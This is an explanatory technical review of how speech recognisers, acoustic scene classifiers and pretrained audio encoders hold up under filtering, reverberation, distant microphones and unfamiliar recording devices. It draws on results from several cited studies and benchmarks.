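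Training with noise that matches a disturbance's frequencies doesn't guarantee protection against that disturbance. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average spectrum as a simulated fog. Accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network was more robust to other low-frequency disturbances. A spectrum describes the energy at each frequency but not how the waves line up, so noise with the same spectrum as fog forms random blotches instead of a coherent haze. For audio, this suggests that training with added noise may not protect a classifier against equalisation, even if the noise has the right spectrum. Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, which trains networks on varied image edits and improved accuracy on nearly every type of disturbance they tried.

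*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) ranks frequencies by their importance to a network in identifying each class, then tests the network on images that keep only the top-ranked ones. When images kept only the top 1% of frequencies for "ox", a network called VGG16 still labelled 76% of the oxen correctly, but it also labelled 35% of the other images as oxen. If the ten classes in the test were equally common, only about one in five of the images it labelled "ox" would have contained one. Another network, ResNet18, recognised 90% of zebras from their top-ranked frequencies and mislabelled 12% of other images as zebras.

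Later training methods removed some of these shortcuts and left others. Training ResNet18 with AutoAugment prevented a shortcut for container ships. A version trained on images repainted in artistic styles still had shortcuts for oxen, Siamese cats and golden retrievers.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the method to all thousand ImageNet classes. It counts a class as subject to a shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images from their dominant frequencies alone. The 2023 study accounted for false alarms, but this rule does not. A network that labelled every strange-looking image "ox" would therefore appear to have a shortcut for oxen, even if it had learned nothing about their frequencies. The rule also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful cue, such as the characteristic spatial frequencies of a zebra's stripes.

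### Can a cue that people don't notice be valid?

A classifier need not use the same cues as people. The high-frequency detail in the ImageNet experiment helped a network to classify photographs it had never seen, so it carried real information about them. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues accept that machines may extend human hearing, and object only that sound below 20 Hz has no evident connection with genre. When the label concerns how a file was made, as with AI-generated audio, a classifier may be right to look for inaudible traces.

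Whether a cue is valid depends on the task. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues (2019) point out that tempo is a legitimate cue to dance style, because it limits which steps are possible, but not to rhythmic pattern, which stays the same when the music speeds up slightly. Artist identity is likewise a confound in a test of whether a system has learned what defines a genre.

A valid cue should still predict the label in recordings collected by other people, with different artists, studios and equipment. GTZAN's inaudible content largely failed a mild version of this test, in which classification accuracy fell from 60.4% to 22.5%. Testing a whole classifier on another collection is less informative, because the labels may differ too. *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Network Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions* (2026) cites a study in which people's agreement on 19 genres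 ranged from 26% to 71%, and another that attributes poor results across collections to inconsistent use of labels such as "rock". It is better to test the suspected cue alone, on recordings labelled by the same people.

Explaining why the cue goes along with the label also helps, provided the explanation makes a prediction that could fail. One explanation was that deep bass is typical of hip hop. A filter should then have harmed the classification of hip hop most, but it did not.

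The remaining 22.5% in GTZAN could reflect something about the genres, such as the equipment studios used when each was popular, or an accident in how the collection was assembled. Comparing vinyl, CD and radio transfers of the same songs could show which. If the inaudible content changes with the transfer, it comes from the copy, not the music. If it stays the same across transfers and also predicts genre for new artists, a classifier may have found a real regularity that listeners cannot hear.

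## How do speech and sound recognisers cope with new microphones and rooms?

Sturm, Gouyon and colleagues searched for filters that would change a classifier's answers. In ordinary use, the phone, telephone line or room sets the filter, regardless of the classifier's answers, so the errors are closer to the average case than to the worst case. Current speech recognisers transcribe muffled speech almost as well as clear speech, but they make many more mistakes when echoes are strong or when the microphone is far away in a noisy room. Small classifiers that identify everyday scenes from sound lose accuracy on recordings from devices missing from their training data.

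### What changes with the microphone and with the room

A microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, so replacing it has much the same effect as changing an equaliser setting. Phones complicate this with noise suppression and automatic level control, which are not fixed filters.

A new microphone may also lose information, depending on where noise enters. Noise in the room passes through the microphone together with the speech, so the microphone's filtering leaves their ratio in each narrow band unchanged. Hiss from the electronics is added after that filtering. If the speech in some band is 15 dB above the hiss, and a new microphone with equal hiss is 20 dB less sensitive there, the speech falls to 5 dB below the hiss. Boosting the band afterwards raises both equally, so it can't separate them.

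A room adds delayed copies of the sound, and their effect depends on both the room and the microphone's distance from the speaker. The direct sound loses about 6 dB with each doubling of distance, while the reverberation stays at roughly the same level throughout the room. If the two are equally strong at 1 m, the direct sound is about 12 dB weaker than the reverberation at 4 m. Background noise also tends to stay at the same level, so moving the microphone away weakens the direct speech relative to both the reverberation and the noise.

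### Acoustic scenes on unfamiliar devices

DCASE, a yearly challenge in recognising everyday sound, has tested the effect of new recording devices. In 2025, twelve teams built classifiers that assign a recording to one of ten scenes, such as an airport, a park or a tram. Six of the eleven test devices also appeared in the training data, and the other five were new. Four of the eleven are real recorders. The organisers simulated the other seven by applying measured impulse responses and some compression to recordings from one of the real devices.

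The classifiers had to be small. The winning one has about 61,000 parameters, while a current speech recogniser can have more than a billion. The classifiers also received the name of each known device. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended use, with a general model for unknown devices and adapted models for known ones. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for three systems.

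| System | Known devices | Unknown devices | Known cities | Unknown cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 64.1 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Organisers' baseline | 55.4 | 49.0 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Entry with the largest gap | 60.0 | 46.6 | 55.5 | 55.6 |

All 31 entries were less accurate on the unknown devices. New cities made almost no difference to these three systems, so their losses came from the unknown devices. The entry in the last row beat the baseline by 4.6 points on known devices but was 2.4 points below it on unknown ones. A test with only known devices would have ranked these two systems in the wrong order for someone using an unknown device.

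The size of the gap depends heavily on device D, the one real recorder among the unknown devices. The winning entry labelled 70.6% of recordings from device A correctly, but only 47.5% from device D. On the simulated devices, it averaged 61.3% for the three known ones and 58.3% for the four unknown ones, while the baseline averaged 50.1% and 49.4%. An unfamiliar impulse response therefore lowered these systems' accuracy by three percentage points or less, although the simulated devices may resemble each other more than real ones do. Device D may be difficult for reasons other than its impulse response, such as noise or processing inside the recorder.

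Adapting a classifier to the known devices can also widen the gap between known and unknown devices without worsening results on the unknown ones. One team submitted three entries with identical results on the unknown devices, averaging 54.1%. On the known devices, the entries scored 54.8%, 56.2% and 59.8%, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 5.7 points.

Some scenes are hard to identify on any device. The winning entry recognised 88% of the parks but only 34% of the pedestrian streets. Without results from human listeners, we can't tell how many of those recordings contain enough information to identify the scene. DCASE (2026) had no task on scene classification across devices, so the 2025 results are the challenge's latest on this problem.

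### Muffled, echoing and distant speech

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds enough words.

Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Mega-ASR*, tested recognisers on 5,000 English and Mandarin clips, 1,500 of them real recordings and the rest clean speech with simulated effects. Three of their conditions are relevant here:

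- Obstructed speech comes from behind a wall, door or mask. The simulation removes high frequencies with a low-pass filter, then adds some reverberation and lowers the volume.
- The echo condition represents places such as garages and large halls. The simulation combines dense reverberation, a mild cut in the bass, and separate delayed copies.
- Re-recorded speech comes from one device's loudspeaker and reaches another device's microphone. The simulation reduces the bandwidth, adds noise and applies two filters.

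The table gives word error rates in per cent, for real recordings and then for simulated ones.

| Recogniser | Obstructed | Echo | Re-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 3.1 / 6.0 | 25.3 / 39.9 | 18.3 / 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 1.6 / 2.8 | 15.6 / 28.8 | 13.4 / 22.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.5 / 1.6 | 24.0 / 26.6 | 8.7 / 18.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 / 2.7 | 8.8 / 14.9 | 8.4 / 19.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 14.6 | 9.6 / 19.4 |
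| Mega-ASR | 1.6 / 1.2 | 8.6 / 12.6 | 7.7 / 14.2 |

Mega-ASR is a version of Qwen3-ASR that Xie and colleagues trained further on simulated effects like these.

The error rates for obstructed speech are close to those for clean speech. Qwen3-ASR, for example, gets 1.6% of the words wrong on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. Losing treble therefore does little harm to these systems, even though a low-pass filter removes information that an ordinary tone control would keep. Speech is redundant enough across the spectrum that the remaining frequencies are enough to recognise it. The much higher error rates for re-recorded speech suggest that filtering does more damage when combined with noise. The columns do not show how many errors each effect added, because Xie and colleagues give no error rates for the same clips without the effect, and the effects may differ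 in strength.

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, compared altered speech with the original. They applied one effect at a time to 947 English utterances, some read aloud and some from conversations. The reverberation times were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, and the distant microphones were 4, 8 and 16 m away in a simulated room. The table gives the average word error rate of seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper-large-v3.

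| Effect | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Landline telephone (G.711) | 10.4 | 20.5 |
| Older mobile telephone (GSM) | 5.2 | 22.9 |

Reverberation more than doubled the errors on read speech, and distance nearly quadrupled them. The telephone results are odd, because GSM compresses the sound more heavily than G.711 but added only 1.1 points to the error rate on read speech, while G.711 added 6.3. Both formats discard everything above 4 kHz, so missing treble cannot explain the difference. A few disastrous transcripts might explain it. For example, one recogniser turned a telephone-coded sentence about Tibetan meditation largely into a string of "[sigh]" labels.

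Average error rates hide such cases. As reverberation increased, the average error of the recogniser Qwen2-Audio rose gradually, but its 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. A user in an echoing room may therefore find that the recogniser transcribes most sentences well but turns a few into nonsense.

Real rooms show how distance and noise combine. Xie and colleagues also used VOiCES, a collection of speech recorded in four rooms with near and far microphones. In some recordings, other people's voices played in the background, which researchers call babble. These are the word error rates for Qwen3-ASR:

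| Room | Near, quiet | Far, quiet | Near, babble | Far, babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 7.7 | 46.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 54.0 |

In room 4, moving the microphone away added 0.7 points to the error rate and babble added 0.8, but together they added 52. Since the room's echoes and the babble each did little harm alone, the speech probably became too weak relative to the babble once the microphone was far away. With the far microphone in the same room, music or a television gave error rates of only 12 to 13%.

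Altered copies of a well-known test set can make a recogniser look more robust than it is, because a recogniser that has already learned the transcripts may reproduce them without picking up the words clearly from the audio. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looks for this behaviour in noisy and reverberant copies of real recordings. One of its tests masks a spoken number. If the recogniser still writes the number, it must have got it from something other than the masked audio. The test is weaker with reverberation, because echoes carry part of the number past the end of the mask. Tay and colleagues took their read speech from FLEURS, a widely used public test set, so their results could have the same problem.

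### Which errors were avoidable?

If an echo or noise has made a word unrecoverable, nobody can transcribe it reliably, and the error says little about invariance. If another system or a listener can still transcribe the same recording, the words were recoverable. Let e be a recogniser's error rate on a set of recordings, and e* the lowest error rate that any listener or system achieves on them. Then at least

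e - e*

of the recogniser's error was avoidable.

On the simulated echo clips, Whisper-large-v3 made errors on 39.9% of the words and Qwen3-ASR on 14.6%, so at least 25 points of Whisper's error rate were not due to information missing from the audio. Qwen3-ASR's better Mandarin could explain part of this difference, but the two recognisers differ by less than five points on simulated obstructed speech, so most of the 25 points seem to come from the echoes.

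*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) avoids the language problem by using only English, with a clean and a reverberant version of each utterance. Reverberation raised the error rate of all five Whisper models tested, but the rise was smaller for larger models. Every model received the same audio, so the smaller ones must have failed on words that were still recognisable in the recordings.

Xie and colleagues describe a recording of distant speech for which Qwen3-ASR returned an empty transcript and Gemini 3 Pro wrote fluent sentences unrelated to what the person had said. Their own system, Mega-ASR, transcribed every word correctly. They chose the example to show their system's strengths, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens. It shows that two strong recognisers can fail on a recording that still contains enough information to transcribe it.

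A low error rate does not prove that every word was audible, because a recogniser can guess some words from the rest of the sentence. The method is also uninformative when all systems do badly. Mega-ASR still had an error rate of 45.7% with the far microphone and babble in room 4. Only a test with listeners could show whether people would do better.

Tay and colleagues asked people to transcribe samples from their benchmark, and the average error was 4.7%, so most of the speech was evidently intelligible. But they report a single figure for the whole benchmark, which also includes unaltered speech by children, older adults and people with various accents. The result therefore cannot show how much reverberation or distance alone increased listeners' errors.

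According to Xie and colleagues, recognisers mostly confuse single words when the error rate is below about 30%, but above that they start to leave out or invent whole sentences. Information lost from the recording can justify omissions but not invented sentences.

### Listeners and recognisers on the same manipulations

Psychologists have long altered speech in controlled ways to find out which parts of the signal people need. In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) used a series of these standard experiments to compare three speech recognisers with people. The experiments included clipped speech, competing talkers, and changes to the modulations and periodicity of the sound. Some systems resembled people in some tests, but all three differed markedly from people in others, including in their use of spectral invariance, the property most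 relevant to filtering. The newer and more accurate systems tended to match people better.

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested several types of neural network on eight manipulations. Most of these cut the speech into short segments and alter each one. The networks followed the human pattern on five:

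- When each segment plays backwards, people understand speech perfectly with segments of 5 to 50 ms, and partly with segments over 100 ms. The networks failed at similar lengths.
- Shuffling the samples within each segment destroys the local spectrum, and the networks could no longer recognise speech once segments reached about 2 ms. People show a similar steep decline.
- Speeding speech up harms people more than slowing it down by the same factor, and the same was true of the networks.
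- "Mosaic" speech averages the energy over blocks of time and frequency, like the pixels of a coarse image. Both people and networks tolerate longer blocks than reversed segments.
- "Chimaeric" speech combines the slow changes in level of one sound with the fine detail of another. Both respond similarly to the number of frequency bands used.

These similarities do not prove that the networks process speech as people do. Adolfi and colleagues point out that any system will fail if a manipulation removes information it needs. Two very different recognisers can therefore fail at the same point.

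The networks diverged from people when noise or silence replaced some of the segments. People understand speech well even when half of it is missing, provided the gaps are short, roughly 10 to 100 ms. The networks' results varied widely with the length of the gaps. A transformer that takes the waveform directly and was first trained on speech without transcripts matched people most closely.

All the networks failed to reproduce a human result with "repackaged" speech, which is sped up, cut into pieces, and spaced out with silences. People struggle with speech at almost three times its normal speed. They can understand much of it when the silences restore the original duration, but do worse again when the silences get longer. The networks got worse with every increase in silence. Inserting silence removes no information from the speech, so this decline is a failure of the networks.

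Adolfi and colleagues compared the networks' results with curves from earlier human experiments, mostly by looking at the shapes of the curves. The networks and the human listeners did not hear the same sentences, so the comparison shows large differences better than small ones. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that more training or larger networks would not solve the repackaging problem, because the networks lack some mechanism for tracking speech at several timescales. They did not test this by training networks on repackaged speech, though they suggest such training as a way to make the networks more robust.

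Newer speech recognisers have closed much of the gap with human listeners in some conditions. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a press release from AlphaGalileo, describes a study in which current systems sometimes outperformed people in noise. Reverberant rooms remain harder for recognisers. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper with people who have normal hearing, measuring the ratio of speech to noise at which each recognised half of the words. In reverberant rooms, Whisper needed a ratio at least 5.9 dB higher, or almost four times as much speech power for the same noise.

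That figure is for German, and Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German than in US English. If that difference is the same in a room, the gap for English could be as small as 1 dB. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that Whisper might do better than listeners in English without reverberation. Some of the gap in rooms may also arise because people have two ears, which help them separate speech from noise that comes from another direction, whereas Whisper works on a single channel.

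Severe noise still causes trouble, at least in some languages. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested people and two recognisers, one of them Whisper, on forty Arabic sentences played in the noise of passengers boarding. The recognisers did nearly as well as people in moderate noise, but their accuracy fell sharply when the noise was much louder than the speech, much as it did for people with impaired hearing. Blind listeners still recognised 85% when the noise was 10 dB above the speech, so most of the information was still there. None of these later comparisons repeated the repackaging experiment or isolated the effect of equalisation, so they don't show whether newer systems respond to those changes as people do.

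## Do large pretrained audio models change their answers when effects are applied?

Many audio tasks, such as recognising an instrument or the mood of a song, have fewer labelled recordings than speech recognition, so developers often start from the embedding of a large model already trained on other audio. Equalisation, delay and reverberation can change the answers of systems built this way, but how often depends on the model, the task and the effect. How far an effect moves the embedding is a poor guide to how many answers it changes.

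### Testing a frozen model

In the usual test, researchers leave the large model, or encoder, exactly as it is. They compute its embedding φ(x) for each training recording x and train a small classifier, the head g, to predict the label from the embedding. The whole system is

F(x) = g(φ(x))

They then apply an effect T at strength p to the test recordings and compare F(Tₚx) with the correct label as p increases. They choose the strengths in advance and apply each one to every recording, so the test measures the average case, unlike the search by Gouyon and colleagues.

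Either the encoder or the head can cause an error. The encoder may discard information that the task requires, and no head can then recover it. Even when the embedding keeps that information, the head may rely on another part of the embedding that the effect changes. A head trained only on unaltered recordings has had no chance to learn which parts of the embedding change when effects are applied.

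### Does an effect move every embedding the same way?

A short filter adds the same offset to every frame of a log spectrogram. If a pretrained network preserved this pattern, an effect would shift all embeddings in one direction, and a developer could make the head ignore the effect by removing that direction from the embeddings.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, tested this idea on 6,705 three-second excerpts of music featuring eleven instruments. They used three encoders, OpenL3, PANNs and CLAP. OpenL3 was trained to match the sound and pictures of videos, PANNs to classify sounds, and CLAP to match sounds with written descriptions. They applied four effects to the excerpts: volume changes from -40 to +5 dB, low-pass filters with cutoffs from 1.6 to 18.3 kHz, reverberation in simulated rooms of increasing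 size, and bitcrushing, which stores each sample with fewer bits.

For each instrument and effect, the researchers looked for the direction u along which the embeddings' positions, u·φ(Tₚx), correlate best with the rank of the effect's strength. The squared rank correlation averaged at least 0.89 for every combination of model and effect except PANNs with bitcrushing, where it was 0.70. PANNs embeddings hardly changed at bit depths of ten or more. There is therefore a direction along which embeddings move fairly steadily as an effect gets stronger.

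Effects also move embeddings in other directions, which differ between recordings. Suppose two embeddings both start at (0, 0), and an effect moves one to (1, 3) and the other to (1, -3). The first coordinate measures the effect perfectly, but deleting it still leaves the embeddings six units apart. When Deng and colleagues found the best direction for each recording separately, these directions spread over many dimensions.

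That analysis could make the movements look more varied than they are. Bit depths from 4 to 15 give only a dozen points per recording, and in a space of 512 or more dimensions many different directions will put them in the right order. The direction found for each recording is therefore partly arbitrary.

Deng and colleagues obtained better evidence by trying to remove the effect from the embeddings. They estimated the direction or directions of movement in several ways, deleted them, and trained simple classifiers to recognise each instrument. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random excerpt with the instrument than to one without it. Stronger effects usually lowered the AUC more, and deleting directions did little to prevent this. Deleting the average movement raised the AUC by about 0.003 to 0.01 in many cases, lowered it by similar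 amounts in some, and made no difference in many others.

*Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for Myna-Vertical, a music encoder. Linear models could accurately predict how most common audio alterations would change its embeddings. The two results are compatible even apart from the difference in encoders. A linear model predicts the altered embedding as Aφ(x) + b, so the movement is

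(A - I)φ(x) + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding as it is. Unless A equals I, this movement depends on the recording. A single rule can therefore describe an effect that moves embeddings in many directions, and a head could in principle learn that rule, but deleting one direction would not undo the effect.

### Large movements and changed answers

In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*, Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) measured how much audio effects moved embeddings and changed the accuracy of emotion classifiers. They used a different version of CLAP, the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio, and MERT, which was trained on 160,000 hours of music. They kept all three models frozen and classified their embeddings with boosted decision trees, a more elaborate form of the voting trees in the genre classifier that Sturm fooled in 2012.

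They tested these systems on three datasets. EMOPIA has 1,087 clips of pop piano music, each labelled excited, angry, sad or calm. The part of witheFlow they used has 235 recordings of solo instruments. For these, 20 listeners chose any number of emotion tags and rated valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). DEAM has the same two ratings for 1,802 excerpts and songs.

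Katsis and colleagues applied chorus, distortion, phaser, equalisation, delay and reverberation, each at ten levels. Their equaliser has a low and a high cutoff, so it resembles a telephone's restricted frequency range more than a bass or treble control. The delay levels change the time between echoes and how much of each echo feeds into the next. The table shows how the F1 score (the F-score defined earlier) changed between level 1 and level 10 for four of the effects.

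| Effect | witheFlow: Qwen2-Audio | witheFlow: MERT | witheFlow: CLAP | EMOPIA: Qwen2-Audio | EMOPIA: MERT | EMOPIA: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalisation | -0.103 | -0.186 | +0.041 | +0.040 | -0.060 | +0.030 |
| Delay | -0.091 | -0.147 | 0.000 | -0.200 | -0.090 | +0.100 |
| Reverberation | -0.022 | -0.150 | -0.116 | -0.160 | -0.230 | -0.170 |
| Distortion | -0.488 | -0.433 | -0.149 | -0.370 | -0.390 | -0.350 |

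Distortion reduced performance the most. Equalisation and delay lowered MERT's score on both datasets, but CLAP's score rose or stayed the same. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since witheFlow has so few recordings. CLAP's score may also have had less room to fall if it was already low at level 1.

On EMOPIA, MERT's embeddings moved less than CLAP's when effects were applied, but MERT lost 0.06 of F1 under equalisation and 0.09 under delay, while CLAP gained 0.03 and 0.10. To track the movement, Katsis and colleagues selected the 25 features of each embedding that best predicted emotion and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. As the effects got stronger, CLAP's embeddings moved far across the map, especially under delay, chorus and distortion, while MERT's stayed relatively still. The researchers therefore describe MERT as relatively robust.

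Geometry explains how this can happen. Suppose the head is linear, with score w·φ(x) + b, and answers "calm" when the score is positive. If an effect moves the embedding by Δ, the score changes by

w·Δ = |w| |Δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and w, the direction that leads straight across the boundary. An embedding that lies 1 unit from the boundary can move 10 units parallel to it without changing the answer, but a movement of 1.5 units straight across changes it. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, so a random movement of 10 units would bring the embedding about 0.3 units closer to the boundary or further from it. Decision trees have differently shaped boundaries, but again an answer changes only if the embedding crosses one.

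If an embedding moves less than its distance to the nearest decision boundary, the classifier's answer stays the same. If it moves farther, the amount of movement alone doesn't determine whether the answer changes.

The map is also a rough measure, because Katsis and colleagues drew it with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances, so trajectory lengths are hard to compare between models. The ranking also changed with the material. When the researchers applied chains of effects imitating the sounds of Pink Floyd, U2 and Rage Against the Machine to witheFlow, CLAP's embeddings made the shorter, more scattered movements. Equalisation also raised MERT's error in predicting valence and arousal ratings on witheFlow and lowered CLAP's, but on DEAM it raised CLAP's error slightly more than MERT's.

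An earlier paper, *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (Srivastava, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also found that no single distance was enough. It compared OpenL3 with YAMNet, another sound encoder, on two datasets of city noise recordings. YAMNet was more sensitive by the average angle between original and altered embeddings, but OpenL3 moved more on one of the datasets by a measure that compares whole collections of embeddings. OpenL3's accuracy also fell more steeply, but stayed above YAMNet's even at its lowest.

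In that study, high-pass and low-pass filters disturbed both encoders more than reverberation or volume changes did. Srivastava and colleagues were surprised by how strongly OpenL3 reacted to missing treble, and suspected that it had learned a shortcut. Heavily compressed videos tend to have both missing treble and visible flaws, so a network that learns to match sound with pictures could benefit from this cue. They didn't test this explanation.

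### Is a changed emotion label wrong?

An answer counts as correct in the F1 scores if it matches the label people gave the *unaltered* recording. Katsis and colleagues left it to future work to have listeners rate the altered music. Strong distortion made all three systems label more piano clips angry and fewer calm, and many listeners might agree with the new labels, because an effect can change what people feel when they hear a piece, as Wilkie and Harrison found with reverberation.

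The scores therefore show that effects changed the systems' answers, but not how many of the new answers were mistakes or how many answers changed in total. If an effect turns ten correct answers into errors and ten errors into correct answers, the accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Many such exchanges could have occurred under delay, where CLAP's score changed by 0.000.

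Katsis and colleagues suggest that the chains of effects moved embeddings more coherently because artists choose them to evoke stronger emotions. But a chain dominated by distortion could produce the same pattern because it changes every recording's spectrum in a similar way. Connecting these movements to emotion would require listeners' ratings.

### "Warm", "church" and other words

Some encoders, including CLAP, place texts and sounds in the same space, so researchers can check whether applying an effect moves a sound towards the word people would use for the change. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2026), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, tested four such encoders. LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP cover all kinds of sound, MuQ-MuLan covers music, and OpenFLAM can also match words to short stretches of a recording.

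Deng, Pardo and Pappas began with unaltered clips of 61 Chinese and Western instruments. Thirty-four musically trained listeners had rated how well each of 16 words, such as "bright", "dark" and "raspy", described each clip. For each word, the researchers correlated these ratings with how similar each model's embedding of the word was to its embeddings of the clips. The average correlation was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, 0.027 for MS-CLAP, 0.021 for OpenFLAM and -0.011 for MuQ-MuLan. A correlation of 0.117 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ratings. The clips also differed in pitch, loudness and recording conditions, which may have hidden some of the relation.

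The second experiment changed the timbre directly, using equaliser and reverberation settings from SocialFX, a collection in which hundreds of people linked effect settings to everyday words. The researchers took the 20 most common words for each type of effect and applied the matching settings to guitar, piano and a classical ensemble at five strengths. They then measured whether the sound's embedding moved closer to the word's embedding as the effect got stronger. The table gives the percentage of the 60 combinations of word and source in which the sound's embedding tended to move closer, and the average correlation between the effect's strength and the change in similarity.

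| Encoder | Equalisation: approached the word | Reverberation: approached the word | Equalisation: correlation | Reverberation: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| MS-CLAP | 73.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MuQ-MuLan | 68.3% | 88.3% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| OpenFLAM | 56.7% | 48.3% | 0.14 | 0.00 |

An embedding that moved at random would get closer to the word about half the time. Under equalisation, LAION-CLAP's embedding moved closer in 37 of 60 cases, and chance alone would produce a count at least as high about one time in twenty. Under reverberation it moved closer in 50 of 60 cases, far more than chance would be likely to produce. MuQ-MuLan had a similar advantage with reverberation, MS-CLAP had a slight one that appeared only in the correlation, and OpenFLAM had none.

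The advantage may come from the words as well as the effects. Across all encoders, the words that worked best were "haunting", "deep", "church", "spacious", "distorted" and "echo". Training captions probably mention churches and echoes more often than they describe a sound as warm. An encoder could therefore react strongly to an equaliser without having learned which word describes the result.

### What each encoder learned to disregard

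An encoder's sensitivity also depends on its original training task. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, examined this because developers of audio generators use embeddings to score their output. The Fréchet audio distance, or FAD, treats the embeddings of two collections of sounds as two clouds with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂:

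FAD = |μ₁ - μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ - 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the centres of the clouds are, and the second how much their spreads differ. If an effect hardly changes a sound's embedding, the FAD will be close to zero however bad the result sounds.

Jeong computed this distance between original and altered versions of 2,620 speech recordings and 2,000 everyday sounds. The table gives each encoder's average sensitivity to added noise, low-pass filtering and reverberation. The scale is logarithmic, and 1 is the largest distance any alteration in the study produced for that encoder.

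| Encoder | What it learned to do | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | fill in hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.46 |
| EnCodec | compress audio and restore it | 0.45 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | predict hidden parts of speech | 0.42 |
| VGGish | classify sounds | 0.38 |
| CLAP | match sounds with text | 0.31 |
| Whisper | transcribe speech | 0.15 |

The order makes sense because a network has to represent noise and reverberation to restore a sound, while a network that transcribes speech benefits from ignoring them. But Whisper's distances are measured relative to its largest one, so the scale exaggerates its insensitivity if that distance is very large. Whisper reacted far more than the other encoders when Jeong reversed recordings or shuffled pieces of them, which raises this maximum. Jeong also tested only six encoders, which differ in more than their training tasks, and did not ask listeners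 how bad the altered sounds were.

A small FAD does not guarantee stable answers either. Whisper's sensitivity to reverberation was only 0.14, yet Whisper-large-v3 made errors on a quarter of the words in the real echoing recordings that Xie and colleagues tested. Jeong averaged each embedding over the whole recording, which can hide changes in individual words. The FAD also compares the two collections only as a whole, so it can miss changes in which recordings' embeddings exchange positions, as can the divergence that Gouyon and colleagues measured.

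Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*, compared changes of room with changes of sound source. They simulated scenes with a single source and changed either the source (its type, direction, height or distance) or the room (its reverberation time, volume or shape). They measured sensitivity as

1 - (s - μ)/(1 - μ)

where s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and μ is the average similarity of two unrelated scenes. The result is 0 if the embedding stays the same and 1 if it changes as much as it would between unrelated scenes. With μ = 0.6 and s = 0.9, for example, it is 0.25.

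In nearly all of the 13 encoders, changing the source moved the embedding more than changing the room. That is desirable in a system that identifies sounds, but the two changes have no common unit, and replacing one type of sound with another may be a bigger change than making the room larger. Chen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read each property from the embeddings. Some of the encoders with the best results had embeddings that moved relatively little, and some with poor results had embeddings that moved a lot. An embedding can therefore record a property reliably through a small, consistent change.

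### Models that answer questions about sound

Audio-language models such as Qwen2.5-Omni answer written questions about a recording without a separately trained head. In *EchoDistill*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this model on 300 questions under several effects, each at three strengths. It answered 76.3% correctly with clean audio, and on average 75.8% with filtering, 75.4% with a restricted frequency range and 75.8% with reverberation. In a larger test, noise ten decibels louder than the recording lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 59.3%.

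The model can answer some questions from the question and the choices alone, and effects on the audio can't change those answers. These small losses therefore don't show that it handles filtering and room echoes well. When Luo and colleagues replaced the very noisy recordings with silence on 1,200 questions, the model gave only 28 fewer correct answers.

Changes that cancel out also don't show up in the average. After Luo and colleagues trained the model further, its accuracy on noisy audio rose by 3.6 percentage points, or 130 of 3,600 questions, because the training corrected 297 answers but made 167 correct ones wrong. An effect that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point could likewise have changed many more answers than the net drop suggests.

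*AnchorPrompt* (2026) counts how often a model gives the same answer as it did with clean audio. Adding tuned prompts to the model raised this consistency in seven of nine combinations of model and test with one second of reverberation. The effect on accuracy was mixed. A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate if it repeats the errors it made on clean audio.

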